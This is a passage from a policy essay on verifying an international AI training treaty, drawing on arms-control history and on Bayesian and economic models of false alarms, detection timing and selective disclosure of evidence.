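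The team found an unfinished set of empty tunnels, poorly suited to either purpose. A second visit a year later found them unchanged. The visits could not show what the tunnels were originally for, or whether workers had removed something in the nine months after the press reports. The visits did keep the suspicion from destroying the 1994 agreement. But North Korea was also pursuing a different route to a bomb. The United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium, and in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors an enrichment plant at another site.

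### Two large violations that inspectors and spies missed

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material and found none missing. After Iraq lost the war over Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. Information from a defector and images of equipment being moved led the inspectors to trucks carrying parts of electromagnetic separators, uranium-enrichment machines that most experts considered obsolete. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots to keep the inspectors away, but within weeks Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme.

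Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). The IAEA's accounting of declared material did not prevent this because the main enrichment work took place in buildings that Iraq had never declared. Only Iraq's military defeat exposed the programme. The IAEA later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but its failure to detect the programme also made later doubts about Iraq harder to settle. In 2002, American analysts treated the lack of direct evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding its activities.

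The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme was larger and lasted longer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. After signing it, the Soviet government expanded its programme to tens of thousands of employees, many of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. An anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 strengthened Western agencies' suspicions, but they did not know the programme's scale. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. American and British teams visited several sites in 1991, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia never opened its military laboratories, so outsiders could not confirm that all the work had stopped.

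For well over a decade, the Soviet Union developed weapons from diseases such as plague while the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention complied with it. During some of those years, the United States accused the Soviet Union of toxin attacks in Laos that probably never took place. The United States therefore missed a real biological weapons violation and probably raised a false alarm about the same state.

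The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on insiders. If 30,000 people worked in the programme for 15 years and one of them gave the decisive account, the rate was one exposure per 450,000 person-years. The earlier calculation for a hidden AI project assumed a rate 45 times higher, one per 10,000 person-years, for carefully selected staff. Many Soviet employees did not know what their work was for, and very few could leave the country, so a treaty that protected and rewarded informants might lead more people to come forward. It would still be unwise to expect an informant from every large project.

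Six cases cannot provide an error rate. They are among the best-known episodes and leave out every violation that nobody has discovered. Both of these misses lasted for years, whereas the United States dropped its suspicions about Novaya Zemlya in less than three months and about Kumchang-ri in less than a year.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Daley treats this as a political dispute about how much uncertainty each government would accept, because no technical expert had derived either number.

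A calculation supports him. Suppose 20 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test site when they visited it, three inspections would catch the test 15% of the time and seven would catch it 35% of the time. With three inspections, the earlier formula for deterrence would require a penalty almost six times the gain from cheating, and with seven it would require almost twice the gain. But if the cheating state needed five tests that year to develop a useful weapon, five of the 20 tremors would be tests, and the chance of catching at least one would rise to 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven.

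Whether three inspections were enough therefore depended on how many secret tests would matter and how severely other states would punish them, which seismologists could not determine. The Soviet side also had to consider that foreigners could use each inspection to spy.

The two governments never agreed on an inspection quota. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections. Each government then legally carried out hundreds of underground tests. Either quota would have left some risk of a secret test, but comparing it with perfect verification would have missed that the alternative turned out to be unlimited open testing.

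A large enough underground cavity muffles the signal of an explosion inside it. Daley draws on work by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher to show how opponents and supporters of a ban used the remaining uncertainty. Opponents made assumptions about geology and construction that favoured the evader, and insisted that any remaining possibility of cheating was disqualifying. Supporters emphasised how difficult this kind of evasion was and what would happen to a state caught attempting it. An AI treaty would face the same argument over hidden or scattered training. Estimates of what such training would cost a violator could narrow the dispute but not end it.

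### Why access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races cost both sides so much, because inspections that would show whether a state is arming would also show where it is weak. In principle, a state could dispel its rival's fear of secret cheating by letting the rival look wherever it liked, but it usually refuses to expose its weaknesses this way.

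They set this out in a model in which one state may secretly arm and another monitors it. If one leaves out the discounting of future gains, the arming state complies when

[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitoring detects it if it hasn't yet succeeded, S the reward for keeping the deal, G the gain from success compared with being punished, and k the cost of the attempt. The left side is the reward that the state can expect to lose by cheating.

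Suppose S is 4, G is 10 and k is 0.2. If a secret effort has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring has to detect it 31% of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 40% and nothing else changes, monitoring has to detect it 92% of the time.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement is the maximum level of access, beyond which the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather attack or out-arm its rival than keep the deal. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some level of access would always make a deal work, even when cheating was very tempting.

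The historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the dockyards. They reached no such agreement on armies or aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making warplanes. Britain opposed inspections that would have shown how poorly prepared its defences were. In the 1990s, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, which also concealed weapons programmes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

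One weakness of Coe and Vaynman's argument is that they judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials said at the time, and officials who disliked a treaty for other reasons could also cite the danger of spying. Panda and McKeon think the main obstacle to nuclear verification is domestic and international politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic critics have influence only because one side refuses the access that would satisfy them. Their model also leaves out false alarms. They say that a modest rate would not change its conclusions but that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain.

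For AI, the trade-off is likely to be most severe at data centres that the military also uses. Baker and colleagues say that preventing leaks that threaten security has historically been politically crucial for verification, and that protecting trade secrets has mattered less. They cite Coe and Vaynman, and Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). One possible compromise is based on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which inspectors closely monitored reactors and enrichment plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI treaty could likewise monitor commercial sites closely and military ones lightly, but a state could then violate the treaty at a military site.

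### Whether better instruments help

Better technology does not necessarily ease this conflict. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that much of the information a state gathers to check an agreement can also give it a military advantage. Daley similarly claims that improving one part of AI verification can worsen another. For example, measuring power use more finely might catch better disguises but expose more of a model's design. AI adds a further difficulty because it can help violators evade monitors as well as help monitors analyse their data.

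The conflict between detection and the inspected party's privacy is worse for some instruments than for others. Gargiulo and Kulp's results support using a slower power sensor, which would probably give the inspected party more privacy with almost no loss in detection. Daley is probably right that these trade-offs exist, but experiments are needed to measure how severe each one is.

Arms control has already produced a sensor that eased the conflict between detecting violations and protecting military secrets. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. Later in the decade, American negotiators proposed monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was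 banned, but not how a permitted one worked. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) reports that inspectors could tell the missiles apart by their neutron readings. Negotiators accepted that the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, and the two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

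Help Net Security points out that an AI model's parameters give no comparable outward sign of what the model will do in a crisis. This is a serious objection to rules about behaviour or capability, but it matters less for a limit on training, because training measurably affects power use and network traffic.

Cryptography offers a more general version of the narrow sensor. In the methods Lawfare describes, an inspected party runs an agreed program on its secret data and shows the verifier only the result. The verifier can confirm that the party used the right program and data without seeing the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that a compliance test should ideally report only yes or no. Each answer would then reveal at most one bit of information, while a large model takes terabytes to store.

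One yes-or-no answer a day from each of 500 sites would add up to at most 23 kilobytes a year. That is far too little to carry a model, but Baker and colleagues warn that even kilobytes could hold an algorithm or a small amount of data. Secrets could leak this way only if a device were rigged to send them through its answers, so both sides would have to inspect the devices.

An impartial body could do the same job by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this would avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and to keep spies out of its teams, and the UN inspectors in Iraq apparently failed to keep spies out.

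When a yes-or-no check returns "no", inspectors also cannot tell whether the cause was a prohibited run or a missing log file, so an honest operator can clear its name only by revealing more. This is still a large improvement, because in the earlier example of 1,000 sites and two successive checks, about one honest site per round would have to open its records further, instead of all of them.

### After an ambiguous finding

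How a verifier responds to an ambiguous finding matters as much as how often it gets one. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity.

The mildest response to uncertain evidence is to request clarification. Advocates of a permanent commission of experts from all parties cite experience from arms control, and say such a body can deal with misunderstandings promptly and without publicity. In the Novaya Zemlya case, more data and a few weeks of expert analysis resolved the matter. Similarly, a company whose records failed a check could explain that a crash had forced it to repeat a day's work, and supply evidence of the crash.

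If doubt remains, the verifier can investigate the suspicious site or organisation more intensively, for example by rerunning a larger share of the declared work or interviewing more staff. Such investigations cost too much to do everywhere, and their inconvenience gives operators a reason to keep good records. IAEA inspectors sometimes respond to ambiguous findings by taking a complete new inventory of a plant.

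The next step is access that the treaty would not normally allow. The compliance test could give more detail than yes or no, or people could examine declarations that only automated programs had processed. Baker and colleagues would start with the inspected party's own employees, who may already have access through a whistleblower programme, before letting the verifier read the code. North Korea had not agreed to inspections of suspicious sites, so the United States spent months negotiating for a visit to Kumchang-ri. This suggests that a treaty should settle the terms of such access in advance.

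In an emergency, the verifier could demand that the party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. This would show that no violation was continuing on declared chips, though it would do nothing about hidden ones. At a rental price of $2 an hour, two weeks without 10,000 H100s would cost about $6.7 million, and customers who relied on the service would lose more. An honest developer would also fall behind its competitors.

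Finally, the parties could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. Baker and colleagues intend this to deter a state from combining several ambiguous violations into a serious one. Suppose ten findings each have a 30% chance of being a real violation. If the parties punish only findings they are at least 80% sure of, they will punish none of the ten. But if the findings are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one is real. The parties should therefore consider them together, after checking that a single faulty meter did not cause all ten.

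One can work out how sure the verifier should be before taking each step. Let M be the harm from a violation that continues and F the harm from taking the step against an honest party. If the step would end the violation, it is worth taking when the probability of a violation is above

F / (F + M)

Suppose M, the harm from leaving a real violation unanswered, is 100. A request for clarification that does 1 unit of harm to an honest party is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is at least about 1%. A shutdown that does 25 units of harm requires a probability of 20%, and abandoning the treaty, which does 400, requires 80%. The numbers are illustrative, but when responses differ this much in the harm they do, a single standard of proof for all of them makes little sense. In the yellow rain affair, the American government made a public accusation on evidence that justified little more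 than further tests.

### What errors cost under a halt, a cap and a duty to declare

The values of F and M depend on what the treaty forbids.

| Treaty | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Other parties may resume training and end the treaty | The violator may build the strongest model in the world |
| Cap on training | An honest developer loses time, and perhaps secrets, to an investigation | Small for a slight excess, large for a run many times over the limit |
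| Duty to declare | A developer has to explain a run that may have been legal anyway | The other parties lose their warning but can keep developing |

A halt leaves the least room for either missed violations or false alarms. A missed violation could be disastrous, so there is reason to respond even to weak evidence. But a party that believes a rival is secretly training has a strong reason to resume training at once, so a false alarm could restart the race the treaty was meant to stop. Moving the alarm threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other, so the verifier needs more accurate checks, or responses that fall well short of abandoning the treaty.

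Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power much less when everyone already has a hundred. An AI cap that leaves all parties with strong models resembles the limit of a hundred, while a halt to AI development is closer to the limit of zero. The comparison would be weaker if a modest lead in AI let a state pull further and further ahead.

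False alarms are easiest to tolerate under a duty to declare training runs. An undeclared run is a violation even if the model is harmless, but an honest company can usually correct the omission by submitting the missing declaration. If such omissions are common, though, the parties may start to treat every undeclared run as a clerical error and overlook a serious violation.

### Detecting a violation in time

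A true alarm is of little use if the violator already has the model and has copied it. The verifier has to detect the training run and resolve any ambiguity, and governments have to respond, before the violator gains a lead it can use.

Reaching a cap of 10²⁵ operations takes about 290,000 chip-days on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. If detection, clarification and response take 60 days in total, a violator with more than about 4,800 chips could reach the cap before the response. Cutting the total to ten days would raise that number to about 29,000 chips.

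Past disputes took much longer to resolve. If resolving the ambiguity took as long as it did for Novaya Zemlya, about 3,600 chips could reach the cap in the meantime. If it took as long as it did for Kumchang-ri, about 1,000 could. Faster sensors would do little to shorten such delays, because analysis and negotiation took up most of the time. An AI treaty would need deadlines for answering questions and admitting inspectors, and perhaps a rule that the suspicious chips stay off if a party misses a deadline.

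Baker and colleagues say that parties can usually detect violations faster by paying for more frequent checks, and that cutting the delay to a tenth costs roughly ten times as much. They see little point in saving a few hours if officials will then deliberate for days. Chips that were physically unable to run prohibited work would remove the need for fast detection, but nobody has yet shown that such chips could withstand a determined state.

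Under a halt, the deadline for detecting a violation depends on how long the violator would need to overtake everyone else. Suppose the strongest model before the halt took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a hidden project needs about as many to match it. With 10,000 H100s, the project would take about four years, so even slow detection might be enough. With 100,000, it would take less than five months. If the other parties needed three months to restart their own training, the verifier would have to find and confirm the larger project within two months of its start.

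The parties can partly choose that restart time. If they keep their chips in working order under seal, they can resume quickly, so a later warning is enough. But a violator could also start quickly by breaking the seals at its own sites. Dismantling the chips would slow an open breach, but it would also give a hidden project more time before anyone could catch up with it.

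## Why true but selected reports can mislead

In the yellow rain affair, the public had to judge samples that American officials had chosen to publish. Most people would be in a similar position under an AI treaty, relying on audits published by inspected parties, intelligence published by rivals, and summaries released by the verifier. A report can contain only true findings and still mislead because of what its publisher left out. LessWrong's *Filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence selected because it supports or opposes a claim, and describes such evidence as potentially highly misleading but still useful to a careful reader.

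Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of MIRI, gives an example in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that does so one-third of the time. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favours heads could be almost anything, depending on how she chose which flips to mention. If she picked three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed, the chance is 89%. If she names three heads whenever she has at least three, it is 59%. If she always names every head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 6%.

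### Adding the reporting rule to Bayes' rule

A reporting rule is the policy, stated or not, by which someone decides which findings to pass on. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. To include the reporting rule, a reader treats the evidence as "the reporter showed me this finding", not just the finding itself:

odds of a violation after the report = odds before × (e_V × s_V) / (e_C × s_C)

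Here e_V is the probability that the finding would exist if the party were violating the treaty, and s_V is the probability that the reporter would then show it. The terms e_C and s_C are the same probabilities if the party were complying.

Ignoring the s terms does no harm if the reporter is equally likely to show the finding in both cases, because s_V and s_C then cancel. A verifier who publishes every result, or a random tenth of them, meets this condition, but a reporter who looks through all the results before choosing which to show usually does not.

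Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, study the same problem in court, where a litigant decides whether to disclose hard evidence. They find that the evidence can mislead if the litigant's private information is strong enough compared with what the evidence indicates at face value. An inspected party has this kind of private information because it knows whether it is cheating.

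### Five clean audits

Suppose audits are independent, and each comes out clean 95% of the time if a party is complying and 50% of the time if it is cheating. The verifier chooses five at random and all are clean. Each clean audit favours compliance by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1, so the five together favour it by 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1. A reader who initially put the probability of cheating at 10% should lower it to 0.4%.

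Suppose the verifier carried out twenty audits and the inspected party chose five clean ones to publish. It could do this whenever at least five of the twenty were clean, which is practically certain if it is complying and 99.4% likely if it is cheating. The five audits therefore favour compliance by only about 1.006 to 1, and a reader who had put the chance of cheating at 10% should lower it only to 9.95%.

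The s terms account for the difference. Those five audits are still 25 times more likely to all come out clean if the party complies than if it cheats. But when those five are clean, a compliant party has on average about 19 clean audits in all to choose from, and a cheating party has only 12 or 13. If the party chooses five of its clean audits at random, the chance that it publishes exactly those five, averaged over the number of clean audits it might have, is about 1 in 12,000 for a compliant party and 1 in 490 for a cheating one. The compliant party is therefore about 25 times less likely to choose those five, which almost exactly cancels the 25 to 1 ratio in its favor.

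| Audits the party could choose from | How far five clean ones favour compliance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25 to 1 |
| 6 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 8 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 1.006 to 1 |

If the party can leave out even one audit, the other five lose much of their value, because a reader who sees only those five can't tell which row of the table applies.

A party that publishes some bad results may still be hiding others. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) analyses a sender whose readers cannot check what it left out or how much data it had. The sender's best strategy is roughly to choose a flattering claim and publish a large body of data that looks as it would if the claim were true. Suppose readers expect a compliant party to pass 95% of its audits, and a cheating party passes about 200 of 400. The cheating party could match the expected rate by publishing 190 passes and ten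 failures. The paper also finds that extra data helps the sender even when it is not informative, so a party has a reason to collect more than it needs when data is easy to collect.

A party can also get more results to choose from by repeating a test in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender whose first test is public but who may run further tests that the other side sees only if the sender discloses them. In the audit example, a cheating party that can try up to five times in private has a 97% chance of at least one clean result. One published clean result then favours compliance by about 1.03 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 for a clean result from a single public audit.

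### Ten alarming images

Selection can also make an honest party look guilty. Suppose an accuser examines satellite images of 1,000 lawful sites, using a method that falsely flags 5% of such sites. The accuser finds about 50 alarming images and publishes ten.

If the accuser had picked ten sites at random, the images would be very strong evidence of cheating, since the chance that all ten would be false alarms is about one in ten trillion. But someone who searches 1,000 sites will practically always find ten alarming images, whether or not anyone is cheating. The ten images are therefore almost no evidence of a violation. They may still help inspectors decide where to look next, although most alarms will be false if violations are rare.

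The total number of alarms would be more informative. If all 1,000 sites are honest, the total will usually fall between 37 and 63 and almost never reach 90.

Selected reports can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Suppose 20 analysts each watch 50 of these sites, all of them lawful, and each analyst who finds any alarming images sends the minister only the worst one. The minister will receive about 18 alarming images, even though every analyst has done the job properly.

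### Listening to one side

Yudkowsky calls someone who argues for a conclusion chosen in advance a "clever arguer". In his example, an advocate who may say only true things tries to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The advocate points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, but does not mention signs that the box may be empty.

Readers can learn much less from the advocate's conclusion than from his evidence. In *The Bottom Line*, a companion essay, the advocate's written conclusion shows only which box's owner paid him more, whereas an impartial investigator's conclusion depends on the signs. Similarly, a government that had already decided to leave a treaty would accuse its rival of cheating whatever its intelligence services had found. Readers would learn little from the accusation, but any satellite images the government published could still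 be informative.

Ignoring everything an advocate says would be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that people can use the idea of filtered evidence to dismiss any argument they dislike. He thinks a reader who already knows the best evidence on both sides has little reason to discount an unwelcome fact because an opponent mentioned it. Selected evidence is most likely to mislead someone new to the dispute who has heard only one side.

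When the advocate stops also matters. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each good point and then drop sharply when the advocate finishes, because the listener learns there are no more. If a party publishes every clean audit it has and stops at five out of twenty, the other fifteen were not clean, which would practically never happen to a compliant party. If a confidentiality rule allowed it to publish only five, readers could infer nothing about the other fifteen from its stopping there.

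Weak selected evidence can even count against the accusation it is meant to support. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* models this effect statistically. Suppose that if a rival were cheating, an accuser would have a 60% chance of getting a clear image and would certainly publish it. If the accuser publishes only ambiguous images, which it could find even if the rival were complying, a reader who initially thought cheating was 10% likely should lower that estimate to about 4%.

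Reports that go against the reporter's interest deserve more weight. Montanari and Nunnari (2023), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, ran an experiment with two sources biased in opposite directions. A source that knew the truth reported it, and one that did not know reported whatever it preferred. In this set-up, a report that contradicts the source's bias must be true. The inference is weaker for real governments because they may also lie. Still, a report that a party has broken the treaty is better evidence when it comes from that party's ally than from its enemy.

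Courts deal with one-sided advocates by hearing both sides. In theory, as Yudkowsky describes it, either the prosecution or the defence has a motive to present each piece of evidence, so the court will see all of it. Equal time for both sides may still mislead. In an example from *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a fifth of all observations have the value 9 and the rest have the value 4, so the true average is 5. If one advocate shows only 9s and the other shows an equal number of 4s, a reader who simply averages them gets 6.5.

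Cao and Sun show that the average is correct if each side receives equal space and loses the space for any observation it withholds. The advocate who wants a high number can then fill only a fifth of its space with 9s, while its opponent fills four-fifths of its own with 4s. This result assumes that both advocates have large pools of the same kind of evidence. Under an AI treaty, the inspected party would hold most of the relevant logs, and its accuser could not publish logs it had never seen.

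### Why silence should be bad news

Two economists found in 1981 that, under certain conditions, a party with something to hide cannot gain by keeping quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of apples. The buyer knows that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may not lie but may be vague. If he says there are at least six apples, the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

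The same reasoning could apply to compute accounting. Suppose every operator can prove what share of its computing went to declared work. Operators that can account for all of it will say so, to distinguish themselves from the rest. Everyone then knows that the silent operators can account for less than 100%, so those at 99% will also report their share to avoid being grouped with worse ones. This continues until only the worst operator has nothing to gain by reporting, and others can tell from its silence that its share is the lowest.

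*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

The result would be very useful for a treaty, because parties would reveal their own violations without any inspector having to search for them. But it depends on strong assumptions:

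- The party has the evidence, and readers know that it does.
- Readers can check what the party discloses, so it cannot lie.
- Disclosure costs the party nothing apart from what readers conclude about its compliance.
- Readers notice what is missing and assume the worst.

Milgrom recognises that his model makes a demanding assumption, which is that the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests that in a more realistic model the number of pieces of data would be random and impossible to verify, but he does not develop one.

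He analyses a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst piece shown. The buyer misses some information but is not fooled. A reader who knew that a party had chosen which five of twenty audits to report could be equally careful. The reader would learn little about the other fifteen, but would not mistake the five for a random sample.

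### Silence with an innocent explanation

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without affecting future earnings. He answered that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has a bad forecast or none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes the general point that a seller with sufficiently bad news can imitate one who has no news.

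The effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a complete log proves compliance, a compliant party that has one always shows it, and a violator never shows anything. The chance that a silent party is a violator is then

b / (b + (1 − b) × m)

where b is the share of parties that are violating the treaty and m is the chance that a compliant party has no complete log to show. If 10% of parties are violators and compliant ones never lose a log, every silent party is a violator. If compliant parties lose 1% of their logs, 92% of silent parties are violators, and if they lose 20%, only 36% are. Crashes and faulty storage would therefore protect violators even if they never caused a false alarm.

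Inconclusive tests have a similar effect. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test is sometimes inconclusive. If the test shows that the product is bad, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot tell whether the test was inconclusive. An operator whose rerun failed could likewise stay silent if honest reruns were sometimes inconclusive.

Evidence usually comes in degrees, so a party may disclose some findings and hide others. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) finds that investors' uncertainty about what managers know leads to partial disclosure. This suggests that treaty parties would publish their better results and withhold the worse ones, and that the withheld results would look like gaps in the records.

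A party may also have complete evidence and a lawful reason to withhold it. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) offers a theory of why managers disclose only some of what they know, even when they could prove all of it. Some information is proprietary, meaning that publishing it could reduce the firm's future earnings. At an AI data centre, a log that proved compliance might also reveal a training method or military work that the treaty permits. If 30% of compliant parties withheld their logs for such reasons and none lost them, only 27% of silent parties would be violators.

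Unlike a party that has lost a log, this party could end the suspicion by revealing a secret. Reacting more strongly to silence would lead more parties to disclose, but it would also punish compliant parties that would rather accept the penalty than reveal their secrets. American officials made a similar mistake in interpreting Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s.

### Do readers notice what is missing?

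Even when a party's silence should reveal that it is hiding something, readers still have to infer this. Economists have used laboratory games to test whether people do. In these games, one player has information and decides what to show another player.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what they had not seen. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. If governments are equally good at judging their audience, they will know roughly how much they can leave out of their reports.

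A party can also seem open by disclosing only part of the evidence. In the experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders revealed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes rather than one, because they expected receivers to be suspicious if they disclosed only one of the two. The receivers did not become more suspicious. An operator that publishes its power readings but not its network records might therefore benefit from looking transparent, even though readers should ask why it left out the network records.

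In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the five clean audits. An informed sender chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the researchers varied how much evidence was available and how much the sender could disclose. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions and suggested that the problem was selection more than concealment. Cao and Sun cite this experiment and the one by Jin and colleagues as evidence that people correct too little for selection, but not that they ignore it completely.

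In the audit example, a reader who ignored selection would lower a 10% suspicion to 0.4%, while one who corrected for it fully would stay at 9.95%. The experiments suggest that many people would end up somewhere in between, but they don't show where in that range people would fall for a real treaty. Professional analysts would probably do better than the public, especially if they knew how many audits had taken place.

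Practice at reading selected reports may help treaty parties less than one would hope. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information when they did not get repeated feedback. Feedback can arrive within minutes in a laboratory, but treaty parties may wait years to learn what a rival withheld, as they did with the Soviet biological weapons programme, and they never learn if the concealment succeeds.

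## Selective disclosure by states, companies and inspectors, and its remedies

Several parties handle an odd reading from a data centre's power meter before the public hears of it, if it ever does. Suppose a verifier runs 100 checks at a site and ten raise an alarm. The operator attributes two of the alarms to a faulty meter and never reports them. Its government withholds four more because they concern a hall that the army uses. The inspectorate clears two of the remaining four after a second test and publishes the other two as unexplained. The public therefore hears of two alarms in 94 checks, about 2%, although the equipment raised ten in 100. Meanwhile, a rival's intelligence service has learned of three alarms and passes them to a newspaper. The newspaper prints the most dramatic one, so its readers know only about a single check that the site failed.

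Each of these decisions could be justified. Inspectors ought to dismiss false alarms, and armies do have secrets that a treaty permits them to keep. But outsiders can't tell whether a meter was really faulty or the fault was just an excuse, and applying different standards to good and bad news makes the published findings misleading.

### The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, a bacterial disease that mainly affects livestock. People can catch it by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores. The city also had a military biological laboratory, Compound 19. If spores had escaped from a weapons programme there, the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention.

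The first reports reached the West that October, through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In March 1980 the US embassy asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed meat from sick animals. By then leaks from the White House had made the accusation public.

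The Soviet Union released its evidence slowly. A medical article in 1980 gave no number of patients and mentioned no deaths. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later helped to refute the yellow rain charge, had advised the US government on the outbreak that year and kept asking Soviet officials for more information. In April 1988 three Soviet physicians came to the United States and spoke to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists. They said that 96 people had fallen ill and 64 had died, and gave daily admissions for the first weeks. They also showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines, and reported contaminated meat in patients' refrigerators and sick livestock in at least eight villages and settlements south of the city.

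Meselson (1988), in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, called this account plausible and consistent with earlier outbreaks. He had some reason to, since anthrax was common among animals in the region and doctors can hardly distinguish inhaled anthrax from swallowed anthrax by symptoms alone. The following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Wampler and Blanton think the collapse of the yellow rain accusation probably deepened his distrust of the intelligence agencies, which were also making the Sverdlovsk charge. If so, that false alarm made him less likely to believe the Sverdlovsk charge, which was true.

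The agencies were right that spores had escaped. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, admitted it to President Bush in February 1992, and Meselson took a team to the city that June. The KGB had reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. But two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples. Slides from the area between the victims' lungs showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

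After a second visit, Meselson's team published *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran downwind from the military site to the southern city limit, and livestock had died further along the same line. Maintenance staff at the site had failed to replace a filter.

The official explanation was false, but many of the findings that the physicians presented in 1988 may have been true. Livestock had fallen ill, because the cloud of spores reached them too. The physicians said that the victims' lungs were not inflamed, which is compatible with inhaled anthrax because its characteristic damage lies between the lungs. They also disclosed that about 70% of the patients lived in southern Sverdlovsk and nearby suburbs. But they did not provide a list of where each victim had lived and worked. Investigators later identified the cause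 by comparing such a list with wind records. The 200 specialists would probably have learned more from ten autopsies that outsiders had picked at random, with all the tissue, than they did from the photographs.

Some disagreement continued after the admission. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research, while American analysts thought that pounds must have escaped. In 1998 a general in the Russian defence ministry still denied that the laboratory was responsible.

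### The American case on Iraq

In 2002 the US government accused Iraq of keeping chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it also controlled the evidence. In October its intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate for policymakers and Congress, and days later the CIA published an unclassified paper on the same subject. The Senate's intelligence committee compared the two in 2004.

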